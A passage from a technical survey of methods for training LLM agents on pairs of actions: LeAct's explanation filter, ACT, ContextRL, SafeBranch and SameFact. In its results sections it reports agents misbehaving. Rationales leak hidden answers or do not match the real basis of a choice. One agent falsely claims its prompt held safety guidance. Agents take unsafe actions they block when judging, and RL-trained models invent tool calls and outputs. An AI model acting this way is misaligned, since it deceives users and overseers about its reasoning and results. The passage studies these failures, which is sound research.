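4. **Train.** The student learns to write the selected explanation from the state alone, followed by the expert's action. It also practises writing the explanation from the state and summary, as preparation for the next round.

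In poker, the best strategy often mixes actions, for example by folding 70 percent of the time and calling otherwise. The training target is then the expert's probability for each action, and the score is an average over these probabilities.

#### A weight with two factors

The filter is an approximation to a more exact method. The aim is to make the expert action a⁺ more likely when the student reasons by itself. That probability is a sum over every reason c the student might write in state s:

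p(a⁺ | s) = Σ_c p(c | s) · p(a⁺ | s, c)

There are far too many possible texts to add up, so LeAct samples reasons from a writer that has seen the action, with distribution q(c | s, a⁺). To correct for sampling from this distribution, training should give each reason a weight proportional to

[ p(a⁺ | s, c) / p(a⁺ | s) ] × [ p(c | s) / q(c | s, a⁺) ]

The first factor is how much reading the reason raises the action's probability. The second compares how likely the student is to write the reason unaided with how likely the writer is to produce it when told the answer. LeAct keeps the first factor but drops the second, a correction that STaR also leaves out.

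We can score "The mug is in cabinet 3" with both. Suppose the sentence raises the probability of going to cabinet 3 from 0.05 to 0.95. Suppose also that the model would name that cabinet 1 time in 20 unaided, but always does so when told the answer. For comparison, suppose that comparing the two shirts' prices raises the probability of clicking the blue one from 0.6 to 0.95, and that the model writes this comparison 30 percent of the time unaided and 40 percent of the time when told:

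| Reason | Gain in action probability | Unaided vs told | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mug is in cabinet 3" | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The red shirt is over budget and the blue one isn't | 0.95 / 0.6 = 1.58 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 | 1.19 |

The leak easily passes LeAct's test, but its advantage disappears under the full weight because the model still has to guess the cabinet, now when it writes the reason instead of when it acts. Without help, the model has a 5 percent chance of naming cabinet 3 and then a 95 percent chance of going there, which makes 4.75 percent overall. Its chance of going there without the reason was already 5 percent.

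An honest reason would do worse on LeAct's test. For example, "The mug isn't in view, so I'll open a cabinet I haven't checked" leaves the probability of opening cabinet 3 at 0.05. Its log-probability gain is zero, so the filter would discard it.

Restoring the second factor wouldn't be enough, because the weights only compare reasons sampled for the same state. If all eight explanations name cabinet 3, each gets an eighth of the weight and training proceeds as before. The filter would also need a cutoff, such as a product above 1, which would narrowly exclude the leak.

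#### When is it safe to drop the second factor?

Yang, Shi and colleagues argue that the second factor measures whether the writer exploited the answer, not whether the reason helps with the decision. But a reason counts as a leak because its writer exploited the answer. They also say the factor is difficult to compute in practice. Even if every token's probability were available, the factor would be unstable for long texts. An average difference of 0.05 in log-probability per token, over 200 tokens, multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would far outweigh any gain in the action's probability.

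Penalizing the average distance between the two distributions avoids the need for a separate ratio for each text. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) discusses such a penalty, which discourages the informed writer from producing text that would be unlikely without the answer. For the cabinet sentence, the penalty would be log 20, about 3.0. The paper also notes that the penalty doesn't make the informed writer cover all the reasoning that is likely without the answer.

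LeAct's appendix says that dropping the second factor distorts the ranking only if that factor and the gain vary together across reasons. Yang, Shi and colleagues report that they didn't see this. They cite two results as evidence: the filter beats random selection, and two ways of estimating the gain largely agree on which reasons to keep. Neither result measures the second factor. Yang, Shi and colleagues recommend estimating it when the expert's actions have low probability, or when the informed writer concentrates on reasoning that is otherwise rare, as in the cabinet sentence.

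Their games may avoid the problem because the solver's strategy for a hand depends only on what the player can see, so the writer has no hidden card to reveal. The writer can restate the strategy, but a good enough student could in principle work it out from the state.

#### Defences against copying

LeAct's one safeguard against copied answers is to replace the expert's exact probabilities with a rough description, such as "Fold often; call sometimes; raise never." This works for a mixed strategy. When the expert takes a single action, like going to cabinet 3, a similarly vague description would hide which action the writer has to explain. The team also ran two tests for copied answers.

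The first test used a version of Leduc Hold'em, a simplified poker game, with about 47,000 decision points. The team trained one student on the highest-scoring explanation for each state and another on a random explanation from the same pool. The first student played better, so the score picks out useful explanations, but this doesn't show that they are free of leaks.

For the second test, the team split the explanations by whether they quoted any of the expert's probabilities to three decimal places. Among explanations with positive gains, those that didn't had a higher average gain. This is evidence against the simplest form of copying, but the test would miss an explanation that conveyed the probabilities in words, such as "mostly fold".

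The rough descriptions may not always prevent restatement. In a variant where the student imitated its own action instead of the expert's, 93.6 percent of the explanations in the first round's training data restated the expert's strategy verbatim. The student was already close to the expert's strategy, so it could supply the numbers itself. The variants differ in which action follows the explanation, so the standard version's first round may also have contained many restatements.

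#### Results

The main comparison is with expert iteration. In that method the student writes reasons and actions without seeing the expert's choice, and trains on the attempts whose actions come closest to it. Both methods start from the same partly trained model. The table shows two tests on unfamiliar material. In Leduc, the students trained on five card ranks and played with five others. BuilderBench is a simulated robot task in which the agent stacks cubes, and the test used 20 tasks that none of the demonstrating models had solved:

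| Training | Leduc, new ranks (error) | BuilderBench, unsolved tasks (share of cubes placed) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.462 | 0.4815 |
| Direct imitation, no reasons | 2.110 | 0.3980 |
| Expert iteration | 2.071 | 0.4361 |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.5777 |

LeAct's error on the new ranks is about a third of expert iteration's, but still far above the 0.037 it reached when it trained on the whole game. Yang, Shi and colleagues describe the gain as avoiding catastrophic failure, not as clean transfer. On the smaller two-player versions of Leduc, direct imitation did slightly better than LeAct when each student answered once per state. LeAct did better on the largest version, which has about 80,000 decision points. Its error there was 0.092, compared with about 0.50 for each of the other two methods.

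The filter may not account for all of this. Expert iteration normally trains on the student's own actions, while LeAct trains on the expert's. The team tried both kinds of target with both methods on Leduc:

| Method | Trained on the expert's actions | Trained on the student's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| LeAct | 0.157 | 1.057 |
| Expert iteration | 1.028 | 0.443 |

These are errors, so lower is better. LeAct has lower error when each method uses the target that suits it, but it loses this advantage with the other target. The advantage therefore depends on both the reasons and the target. LeAct also gets twice as many training examples per round because it uses each selected explanation in two forms.

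BuilderBench is closer to the work of an LLM agent, and its results are more mixed. On the 26 tasks with successful demonstrations, LeAct placed 35 percent of the cubes in an average attempt, compared with 54 percent for the starting model and 50 percent for expert iteration. An agent that gets one attempt would therefore have done better without the extra training. LeAct led only when the best of 64 attempts was counted, with 89 percent, compared with 82 for the starting model and 70 for expert iteration. Oddly, LeAct placed 58 percent on the tasks no demonstrator could solve, well above its average on the easier ones. The 58 percent may count the best of many attempts, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

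The BuilderBench experiments also didn't use the probability filter. The expert there supplies one action per state, so the team replaced the probability gain with a score for how closely the student's action matched the expert's. An action scored 1 if it had the same type and cube as the expert's and a position within a centimetre, and 0.1 if only the type matched. An explanation passed if it improved this score. The evidence for filtering by probability therefore comes only from games.

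All the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, and the team trained each configuration once. According to the main text, the team reported the best of three rounds, chosen by the evaluation metric itself, which favours any method whose results vary between rounds. According to the appendix, the team instead used an early-stopping rule, and took the BuilderBench results from the first round because of the cost.

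Testing the missing factor directly would take fairly little compute. An experimenter could take the explanations that LeAct has already scored, compute how likely the student is to write each one with and without the summary, and check whether the largest gains go to text it would rarely write unaided. Repeating this in ALFWorld, with the hidden object locations in the writer's prompt, would show how many explanations that leak those locations pass the filter.

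## Rewarding the choice between two actions instead of its explanation

Filters are meant to keep bad explanations out of the training text. In agentic critical training (ACT), Liu and colleagues instead give the model no explanations to copy and reward only its choice of action.

### How ACT works

ACT comes before imitation learning. The full pipeline has four steps:

1. **Pair.** The untrained model proposes one alternative to the expert action at each demonstrated state.
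2. **Choose.** The model compares the two actions, which appear in random order, and learns from the rewards for its choices.
3. **Imitate.** The resulting model learns to copy the expert actions in the usual way.
4. **Reinforce.** In an optional last step, the model writes its own action at each demonstrated state, with no candidates to choose from, and earns a reward for matching the expert.

The choosing step doesn't run the environment, which it has in common with Chen and Yuille's preference training.

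In the shirt example, the prompt would contain the request, the page of results, the available clicks and the two candidates. The model has to reason about which click is better and why, then write out that click in full instead of answering "Action 1" or "Action 2". This trains it to write actions in the form it will need when a task comes without candidates.

The reward has three terms:

- 1 if the chosen action matches the expert's;
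- 0.1 if it doesn't match but the environment would accept it;
- −0.5 if the response lacks the tags that mark the final action, in which case it earns nothing else.

#### From rewards to updates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns these rewards into changes to the model. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, eight in the case of Qwen3-8B. Each response g, with reward r_g, then gets an advantage

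A_g = (r_g − r̄) / σ_r

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Some older methods train a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

Suppose six of the eight responses pick the blue shirt and two pick the red one. The average reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is 0.390:

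| Choice | Responses | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue shirt | 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Red shirt | 2 | 0.1 | −1.73 |

Each wrong response has an advantage three times as large in magnitude as each right one, because wrong responses are rarer in this group. Giving the red shirt a reward of 0 instead of 0.1 would produce the same advantages, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The 0.1 matters only when a group contains a third kind of response. For example, if one of the two wrong responses had no tags, the advantages would be +0.55 for the right choices, −1.11 for the tagged wrong choice and −2.22 for the untagged one.

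If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. A pair is therefore useful only while the model gets it right some of the time but not always.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Let ρ be the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

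where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. If ε is 0.2, a good response gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20 percent. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but Liu and colleagues set it to zero.

ACT doesn't grade the reasoning but still trains it, because the advantage applies to the whole response. When the model compares the prices and correctly picks the blue shirt, the comparison becomes more likely along with the click.

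### Gains over imitation

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on familiar ALFWorld tasks, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Adding ACT before imitation raised scores by an average of 5.85 points across the six combinations of model and benchmark. Adding it before imitation and reinforcement learning raised them by an average of 4.12 points. Without Olmo's 9.23-point gain on ScienceWorld, the second average would be about 3.1 points.

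They also trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on pairs made with Qwen3-8B. Its success rates on ALFWorld, in percent, show what each stage adds:

| Training | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 50.7 | 29.9 |
| ACT alone | 71.4 | 62.7 |
| Imitation | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| ACT, then imitation | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 88.8 |
| ACT, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 92.1 | 91.8 |

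The second row is the most direct evidence that practice at choosing between actions carries over to acting. The model had only picked between two given actions, yet its success rate on new tasks more than doubled. Part of the gain may come from seeing thousands of expert actions in the prompts, which would teach it the environment's commands.

Adding ACT to imitation solved five more of the 140 familiar tasks and ten more of the 134 new ones. When both pipelines ended with reinforcement learning, ACT's advantage shrank to one familiar task and four new ones. Early Experience's written comparisons did as well as ACT with imitation on the familiar tasks.

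ACT also appears to preserve general reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 51.5 percent on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond before any training and 53.4 percent after ACT alone, whereas imitation had lowered its score by about 7 points. The untrained model's score varied by 1.9 points between runs, so the result is better evidence that ACT does no harm than that it improves reasoning. The model was also tested before the imitation stage, so the result does not show whether its reasoning holds up after that stage.

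Liu and colleagues show one trace in which an agent trained with the full pipeline recovers from an error. The agent had cleaned a spoon and tried three times to use it or put it down at a dining table, but nothing happened. It then reasoned that it was still at the sink and had to go to the table first. The training pairs come only from states on the expert's path, so if such recoveries are common, they must come from a more general habit of evaluating actions.

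### Controls with the same pairs

A model that goes through ACT trains for longer and sees wrong actions that the demonstrations don't contain. Either could explain the gains. Liu and colleagues therefore ran some controls with matched training time, and three others that used ACT's pairs but changed the way the model learned from them:

- **Choice alone:** the model imitates the correct action, with no reasoning.
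- **DPO:** the DPO loss replaces the reward.
- **No reasoning:** the model earns ACT's reward but picks an action without writing anything first.

Imitation and reinforcement learning followed in every case. Liu and colleagues conclude that ACT's gains come from its objective, not from extra data or training.

Two results weaken that conclusion. On new ALFWorld tasks, training on the choice alone led to a success rate of 92.78 percent, compared with 91.54 for ACT. On ScienceWorld, the pipeline with DPO scored 33.56 and the one with ACT scored 34.63. The ALFWorld gap is only five successes out of 402, over three runs of 134 tasks, which is too small to show that the simpler method is better. But on this test, the pairs were just as useful without rewards or written reasoning in the first stage.

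The shared later stages may also hide differences between the methods. Imitation after DPO could raise the probability of expert actions that DPO had made less likely, much as the anchor does in Agentic-DPO. That might be why DPO collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but not here. Testing each model right after the first stage would show how much the later stages repair.

### Removing or replacing the reasoning

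To test whether the model's choices depend on its reasoning, Liu and colleagues used 400 held-out ALFWorld pairs to compare the original Qwen3-8B with the same model after ACT alone. They tested each model under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned freely before choosing. In the second, they closed the reasoning section before the model could write in it. In the third, they filled that section with a plausible argument for the alternative action, as if the model had written it, and let the model write only the final choice.

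| Result (percent of pairs) | Original model | After ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Correct with a wrong argument inserted | 2.25 | 50.75 |
| Followed the inserted argument | 81.75 | 28.25 |

With the wrong argument inserted, 16 percent of the original model's responses and 21 percent of the ACT model's gave neither action.

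The original model's 45 percent is below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Some of its free responses may have given neither action. But the alternatives in ACT's pairs come from the original model, so it was probably comparing the expert's action with one it tends to propose itself.

ACT seems to have improved the model's judgement. After training, the model can often tell that an argument for the wrong action is wrong, while the original model accepts nearly any argument.

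The same figures are also consistent with a model whose choices depend less on what it writes. ACT raised accuracy by 41.5 points when the models reasoned and by 34.5 points when they didn't, so most of the improvement appears without any written reasoning. If a model's action is nearly fixed before it starts writing, neither a bad argument nor a good one will easily change it. Reasoning is faithful only if the choice depends on it, so some of ACT's resistance to the inserted text may be a loss of faithfulness.

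Both interpretations are probably partly right. A wrong argument lowered the ACT model's accuracy by 30 points. Accuracy would have stayed near 80.75 percent if the model had ignored the text, and fallen close to zero if it had relied on the text completely. The model's own reasoning also helped, adding 23 correct choices out of 400.

An experimenter could help separate these two possibilities by taking the pairs that the ACT model gets wrong without reasoning and inserting a sound argument for the expert action. The model should switch to that action on most of these pairs if it weighs arguments, but not if it has already decided. Irrelevant text of the same length would be a useful comparison, because the unfamiliar wording may itself cause some of the drop. Letting the model keep writing after the inserted argument would also help, since it had no chance to object in this test.

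Other studies disagree about how rewarding correct answers affects faithfulness. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at earlier and earlier points and recording how the answer changes. It concludes that rewarding the answer isn't enough to create this dependence. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness often declined as reinforcement learning went on in models that read images. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, in which faithfulness improved at first and then levelled off. None of these results concerns a choice between agent actions, so they don't settle which interpretation of ACT is right.

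### What the reward leaves unchecked

ACT avoids the main fault of post-hoc reasons because the model that writes the reason doesn't know which action the expert took. In the mug example, suppose the expert goes to cabinet 3 and the alternative is cabinet 7. The model can only guess between them, so about half its responses are right. Right responses get an advantage of about +1 and wrong ones about −1, and these cancel over many rooms. ACT doesn't teach the agent to search, but it doesn't consistently reward naming a cabinet either.

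#### Right choices for bad reasons

Suppose that in the worked group of eight, four responses compare the prices and pick the blue shirt, while the other four write nonsense and guess, two of them correctly. All six correct responses get an advantage of +0.58, including the two lucky guesses. But the average advantage of the four nonsense responses is −0.58, so training still makes nonsense less likely overall.

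Averaging doesn't remove a false reason that always accompanies the right choice. If the model immediately recognises the better click and then falsely writes that the red shirt has poor reviews, it still earns the full reward every time.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models judging which of two texts is better frequently picked the right one but gave a flawed critique of it. Models rarely combined a right answer with invalid reasoning in mathematics, where a problem has so many possible answers, instead of only two, that a faulty derivation seldom ends at the right one.

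Some methods for training these judges also reward the reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the choice by a score for how well the reasons agree with human ones, so a right choice with bad reasons earns little. *R-Align* (2026) has another model compare the judge's reasoning with a reference. Either approach would require the reference reasons that ACT was designed to do without. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* instead gave credit only for correct answers with consistent reasoning, and training collapsed onto easy strategies, such as following correct hints in the prompt.

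#### Shortcuts and wrong labels

ACT shows the two actions in random order, but a model could still use the expert's style as a shortcut. The ALFWorld demonstrations in these experiments all came from one trained agent, which may have habits of its own, and some of the 80.75 percent accuracy without reasoning could come from recognising them.

Wrong labels may become more harmful as training succeeds. Suppose again that 10 percent of the pairs are ties, on which the model picks at random. Almost every group of eight on a tied pair is mixed, so it produces an update. On the other pairs, the model improves and more groups become uniform:

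| Accuracy on the other pairs | Mixed groups on those pairs | Ties among all mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 34% | 25% |
| 99% | 8% | 59% |

Late in training, most updates could therefore come from pairs with no right answer. The model can earn more reward on these pairs only by learning the expert's arbitrary habits, such as taking book 3 instead of book 1. Stopping early would limit this, as would dropping pairs on which the model keeps choosing the expert's action only about half the time, but dropping pairs would also remove some that are hard but valid.

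Another remedy would be to label actions by their results. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label each tool call in a pair with an estimate of how often the task succeeds after it. In their pilot study, the tool that the model ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative at 49 percent of the forks, so a model's own preference is a poor substitute for these estimates.

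The estimates also have weaknesses. Logs seldom record two different calls from the same state, so the team adds pairs from a simulator and from a language model's predictions. The simulator draws each tool's success probability from a distribution centred near the same average, so its labels depend mainly on chance, sequence length and how common each transition is in the logs, and much less on whether a tool suits the task.

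### Choosing the history instead of the action

*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the comparison. Its method, ContextRL, gives the model one answer and two histories, and trains it to pick the history that supports the answer. For the click on the blue shirt, one history might contain a customer with a $20 budget and the other a customer who asked for red. The action is the same in both cases, so a preference for expert-looking actions can't help the model choose.

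The agent experiments use software bugs. The model reads a patch (a set of changes to the code) and two records of an agent investigating a bug, and has to pick the record that led to the patch. On a test set of 200 such pairs, Qwen3-8B did little better than chance.

#### From 66,000 trajectories to 1,000 pairs

Two records about different programs would be easy to tell apart, so Xu and colleagues searched 66,000 coding trajectories for pairs that are hard to distinguish:

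1. Both trajectories start from the same version of the same code repository.
2. Their patches change the same file.
3. The patches also change the same function or class.
4. The bug reports are different but related, for example two faults in the behaviour of one function.
5. A placeholder replaces the text of each edit, so the model can't match the patch by copying.
6. GPT-5.4 rejects pairs with an unclear answer or an obvious giveaway, such as a large difference in length or only one agent having opened the relevant file. People review the cases it is unsure about.

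About 1,000 pairs remained. The last step screens for many of the shortcuts that affect action pairs, but it depends on what GPT-5.4 and the reviewers noticed.

#### A loss on two letters

Despite its name, ContextRL doesn't use reinforcement learning for the choice. The histories appear in random order as options A and B. Let Δ be the score that the model gives to the correct letter minus the score it gives to the wrong one, before it writes anything. The loss is

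L_CA = − log σ( clip(Δ, −5, 5) )

and the total is L_GRPO + λ · L_CA. The GRPO part comes from about 7,000 ordinary coding tasks, with a reward when the agent's patch passes all the tests. The weight λ is 0.005 or 0.001, depending on the model.

This loss can train the model even when it would rarely pick the correct letter. At Δ = −4, the correct letter has a probability of 1.8 percent relative to the wrong one. A group of eight sampled answers would include a correct one only about 14 percent of the time, so GRPO would usually provide no training signal, while this loss has a nearly full-strength gradient. Clipping removes the gradient when Δ is above 5 or below −5, so the pairs that the model gets most confidently wrong have no effect on training.

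#### Results and the conflict with ACT

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Klear-AgentForge-8B, a model already specialised for coding. They also tried two simpler ways of using the same pairs. One imitates the correct letter before GRPO begins. The other mixes the pairs into GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right letter. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified and on a related test, SWE-bench Lite:

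| Training | Klear, Verified | Klear, Lite | Qwen3-8B, Verified | Qwen3-8B, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on coding tasks only | 28.0 | 21.7 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Imitating the choice, then GRPO | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewarding the choice within GRPO | 27.6 | 21.7 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| ContextRL | 30.2 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

ContextRL also beat GRPO on programming puzzles, questions about long documents and a test of finding one fact in a long text. These tests contain none of the constructed pairs, so a trick for spotting the right history wouldn't help. Averaged over all the scores in the comparison, the gain was 3.2 points for Klear and 1.3 for Qwen3-8B, although Xu and colleagues report 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. An image version, trained on 7,000 pairs, gained an average of 1.6 to 2.0 points across 12 tests.

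Rewarding the choice within GRPO is the closest of these methods to ACT, and it achieved almost nothing. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward of 0 or 1, but ACT's reward is about as sparse, so other differences seem more likely to matter. ACT trains the choice in a separate stage, with roughly 10,000 pairs for ALFWorld, while ContextRL's 1,000 pairs make up an eighth of its training data. ACT also prompts the model to reason before it answers, whereas ContextRL prompts it to output only a letter, after two histories that can total tens of thousands of tokens.

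Imitating the choice did serious damage here but worked well as a control for ACT. The format of the answer may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the damage occurred because training the model to reply with one letter made it less likely to write long sequences of commands. GRPO then has little effect, because a group in which every attempt fails produces no update. In ACT's control, the answer was a complete action, and the model was then trained to imitate the expert.

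ContextRL's gains depend on the weight λ. With Klear, only the middle value of 0.005 helped. Values of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave 28.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as GRPO alone, and both fell below GRPO on SWE-bench Lite. Xu and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks they use for the main result, so the gain would probably be smaller on new tasks. Klear's 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 11 more bugs fixed out of 500.

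## Pairs of safe and unsafe actions

In most of the pairs so far, the incorrect action makes the task less likely to succeed, but an unsafe action may be the quickest way to finish the task. For example, an agent that has to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel can get the fan clean by wiping it while it is running.

Labels based on the task's outcome fail here. Suppose an experimenter forks the run so that one branch wipes at once and the other switches the fan off first. Both succeed, and the rule in *Skill or Skip?* would rank wiping at once higher because it takes one fewer step. A written rule, a person or another model therefore has to judge safety separately to supply the label. Authorization makes labelling harder still, because the same command to delete an account is correct if the owner asked for it and wrong otherwise.

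### SafeBranch

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, build pairs from an agent's own unsafe runs. The agent is Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads images as well as text. It works in IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks with safety rules that a program can check. The method has six steps:

1. **Detect.** The program checks the rules before each action and again when the agent declares the task finished.
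2. **Warn.** When an action or a final state breaks a rule, GPT-4o reads the images and the history and writes a short correction. If the problem appears only at the end, GPT-4o also decides which step to redo.
3. **Go back.** The simulator returns to the state before that step, and the agent chooses again with the warning in its prompt.
4. **Remove the warning.** The original prompt, the unsafe action and the new action form a pair.
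5. **Filter.** A language model keeps the pair only if the new action is possible, resolves the hazard and follows from what the agent could see without the warning. The team then reviews what is left.
6. **Train.** The agent briefly imitates the safe actions, then trains on the pairs with the DPO loss.

In the fan example, the agent turned on the sink, soaked the towel and proposed to wipe the fan. This broke the rule that the fan must be off, and GPT-4o told the agent to turn it off first. The agent did so on its second try, which gave a pair with turning off the fan as the safe action and wiping it as the unsafe one. The agent then cleaned the fan and declared the task finished with the sink still running. That mistake can give a second pair, with turning off the sink as the safe action and finishing as the unsafe one.

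The agent broke the rules 853 times in 608 runs. Filtering left 633 pairs, and the team trained on the 475 that came from training tasks.

#### Why the warning has to go

The warning is privileged information, because the agent won't have it when it works alone. If it stays in the training prompt, the model can learn to switch the fan off when a warning tells it to, without checking whether the fan is running. Lee and colleagues trained agents on the same data with and without the warnings, and tested them without warnings on 32 held-out tasks:

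| Training | Warning in training prompt | Tasks completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe actions | Removed | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| Imitation of safe actions | Kept | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | Removed | 59.4% | 28.1% |
| Imitation, then DPO | Kept | 69.0% | 13.8% |

In one trace, an agent trained with the warnings wiped the running fan. In another trace from the same task, it claimed that its prompt included guidance to turn the fan off, although the prompt contained no guidance.

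The warning may still have some influence after it is removed, because the agent read it before writing the safe action and its reason. In the fan pair, the reason on the safe side is that switching off is "necessary for safety", while the unsafe side mentions only the dust. If most pairs follow this pattern, DPO can lower its loss partly by making the model write about safety more often.

#### Results for safety and task success

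Lee and colleagues also tested the agents on 138 variants of the benchmark's tasks that name a different target object. The last row adds GPT-4o as a live critic to the untrained agent:

| Agent | Held-out tasks: completed | Held-out tasks: safely | New target object: completed | New target object: safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.6% | 3.1% | 80.3% | 4.8% |
| Imitation of safe actions | 59.4% | 21.9% | 75.5% | 43.4% |
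| DPO on whole runs | 65.6% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 7.5% |
| SafeBranch | 59.4% | 28.1% | 69.4% | 46.9% |
| Untrained, with live critic | 65.6% | 40.6% | 72.3% | 61.6% |

The untrained agent completed 21 of the 32 held-out tasks, but only one of them safely. SafeBranch completed fewer tasks, 19, but nine of them safely. On the variants, its completion rate was about 11 percentage points lower than the untrained agent's.

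DPO on whole runs hardly helped, even when the team used only pairs in which both runs had completed the task. As with ETO, the loss doesn't identify which step matters. An agent trained this way was asked to put a peach on a dirty plate and finished the task without wiping the plate.

Most of SafeBranch's gain seems to come from the safe actions, since imitating them accounts for seven of its nine safe completions. The contrast with the unsafe actions adds the other two, or 3.5 points on the variants. Its effect is clearer on individual safety rules. On the variants, the agent satisfied 79.5 percent of these rules with SafeBranch and 68.9 percent with imitation.

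The held-out scores are probably too high. The team trained each agent once and chose the checkpoint by its score on these same 32 tasks. Twenty updates after the chosen checkpoint, SafeBranch's rate of safe completions had fallen from 28.1 to 16.1 percent.

The live critic did better than training in both tests, but the rules that triggered its warnings also scored the runs, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real home. The critic also needs GPT-4o for as long as the agent is in use. SafeBranch made 1,875 calls to GPT-4o while building its data, and a critic that checks every step would exceed that number after about 235 tasks.

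### The same action with one fact changed

SafeBranch keeps the state fixed and changes the action. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse in an evaluation of 300 pairs. The two cases in each pair have the same task, history and proposed action, but differ in one fact that determines whether the action is safe. For example, an agent is about to send a copy of some data to a recipient, and the copy contains individual medical records in one case and only regional totals in the other. Other pairs change whether an authorization record covers the action, whether a rule permits it, or whether its purpose falls within the user's consent.

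Six models responded to each version in three ways:

- **Judging:** the model answers ALLOW or BLOCK.
- **Checkpoint:** the model issues the proposed action or stops. The prompt says that this is only a decision and that no tool will run.
- **Acting:** the model continues the task with the proposed action, a different one or a stop.

Chen and colleagues measure sensitivity, which is how much the response changes when the fact changes. For example, when judging actions, GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4 percent of the unsafe ones and 0.6 percent of the safe ones, a sensitivity of 58.8 points.

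| Model | Judging | Checkpoint | Acting | Unsafe actions taken when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 58.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 59.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 62.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 | 98.3% |

All six models responded less to the fact when acting than when judging. GLM blocked most of the unsafe actions as a judge and took nearly all of them as an agent. The size of the drop varied by model and by the kind of fact. When the fact was an explicit rule, Qwen's sensitivity fell from 94.5 to 79.6 points and DeepSeek's from 88.3 to 5.8. No standard adjustment can therefore convert a model's judging score into an acting score.

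A follow-up experiment varied the prompt and the available actions separately. Telling the models that they were only making a decision raised sensitivity in all of them, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Limiting them to taking the proposed action or stopping raised sensitivity in some models and lowered it in others.

These figures may overstate how unsafely the models would act in real work. The agent's prompt in the follow-up describes the environment as an inert mock sandbox, so some models may have treated the harm as not real. The pairs are also imperfect, since two annotators checked 120 of them and both approved every aspect of 105.

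#### What this implies for training

Chen and colleagues did not train any models, so the implications for training are inferred. If both actions in every pair start from the same state, a model can lower the loss by learning to avoid an action altogether. In the fan pair, the model should learn to check whether the fan is running. But it could equally learn to press the switch before wiping anything electrical, which would turn on a fan that was off.

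A second pair, from a state where the fan is already off, would rule this out:

| State | Correct action | Incorrect action |
|---|---|---|
| Fan running | Press the switch | Wipe the fan |
| Fan off | Wipe the fan | Press the switch |

Each action is now correct once and incorrect once, so a general preference for either gains nothing. ContextRL's paired histories prevent the same shortcut.

SameFact also gives a reason to test trained agents by letting them act. A model that has learned to pick the safe action from two candidates may still take the unsafe one during a task, when it isn't asked to compare the two.

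### Abstaining when a tool is missing

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs whose labels depend on whether the agent has the tool it needs. If the tool is missing, the agent says so in the preferred response and invents a tool and its output in the rejected one. If the tool is available, the agent calls it in the preferred response and refuses to help in the rejected one.

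They started from ReCall-7B, a Qwen2.5-7B model after reinforcement learning on tool use with written reasoning. They tested it on 296 requests with no tools and another 296 with only an irrelevant tool. A second model judged whether each response invented or misused a tool, or gave an answer that it couldn't have obtained without one. Task reward comes from a separate set of problems where the right tools are available:

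| Model | Invented or misused, no tools | Invented or misused, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning doubled the reward and made the model invent calls in almost every case. The written instruction barely changed this. DPO reduced the rates by 34.4 and 28.6 points, but the reward fell by about a quarter. The model also still invented calls more often than it had before reinforcement learning.

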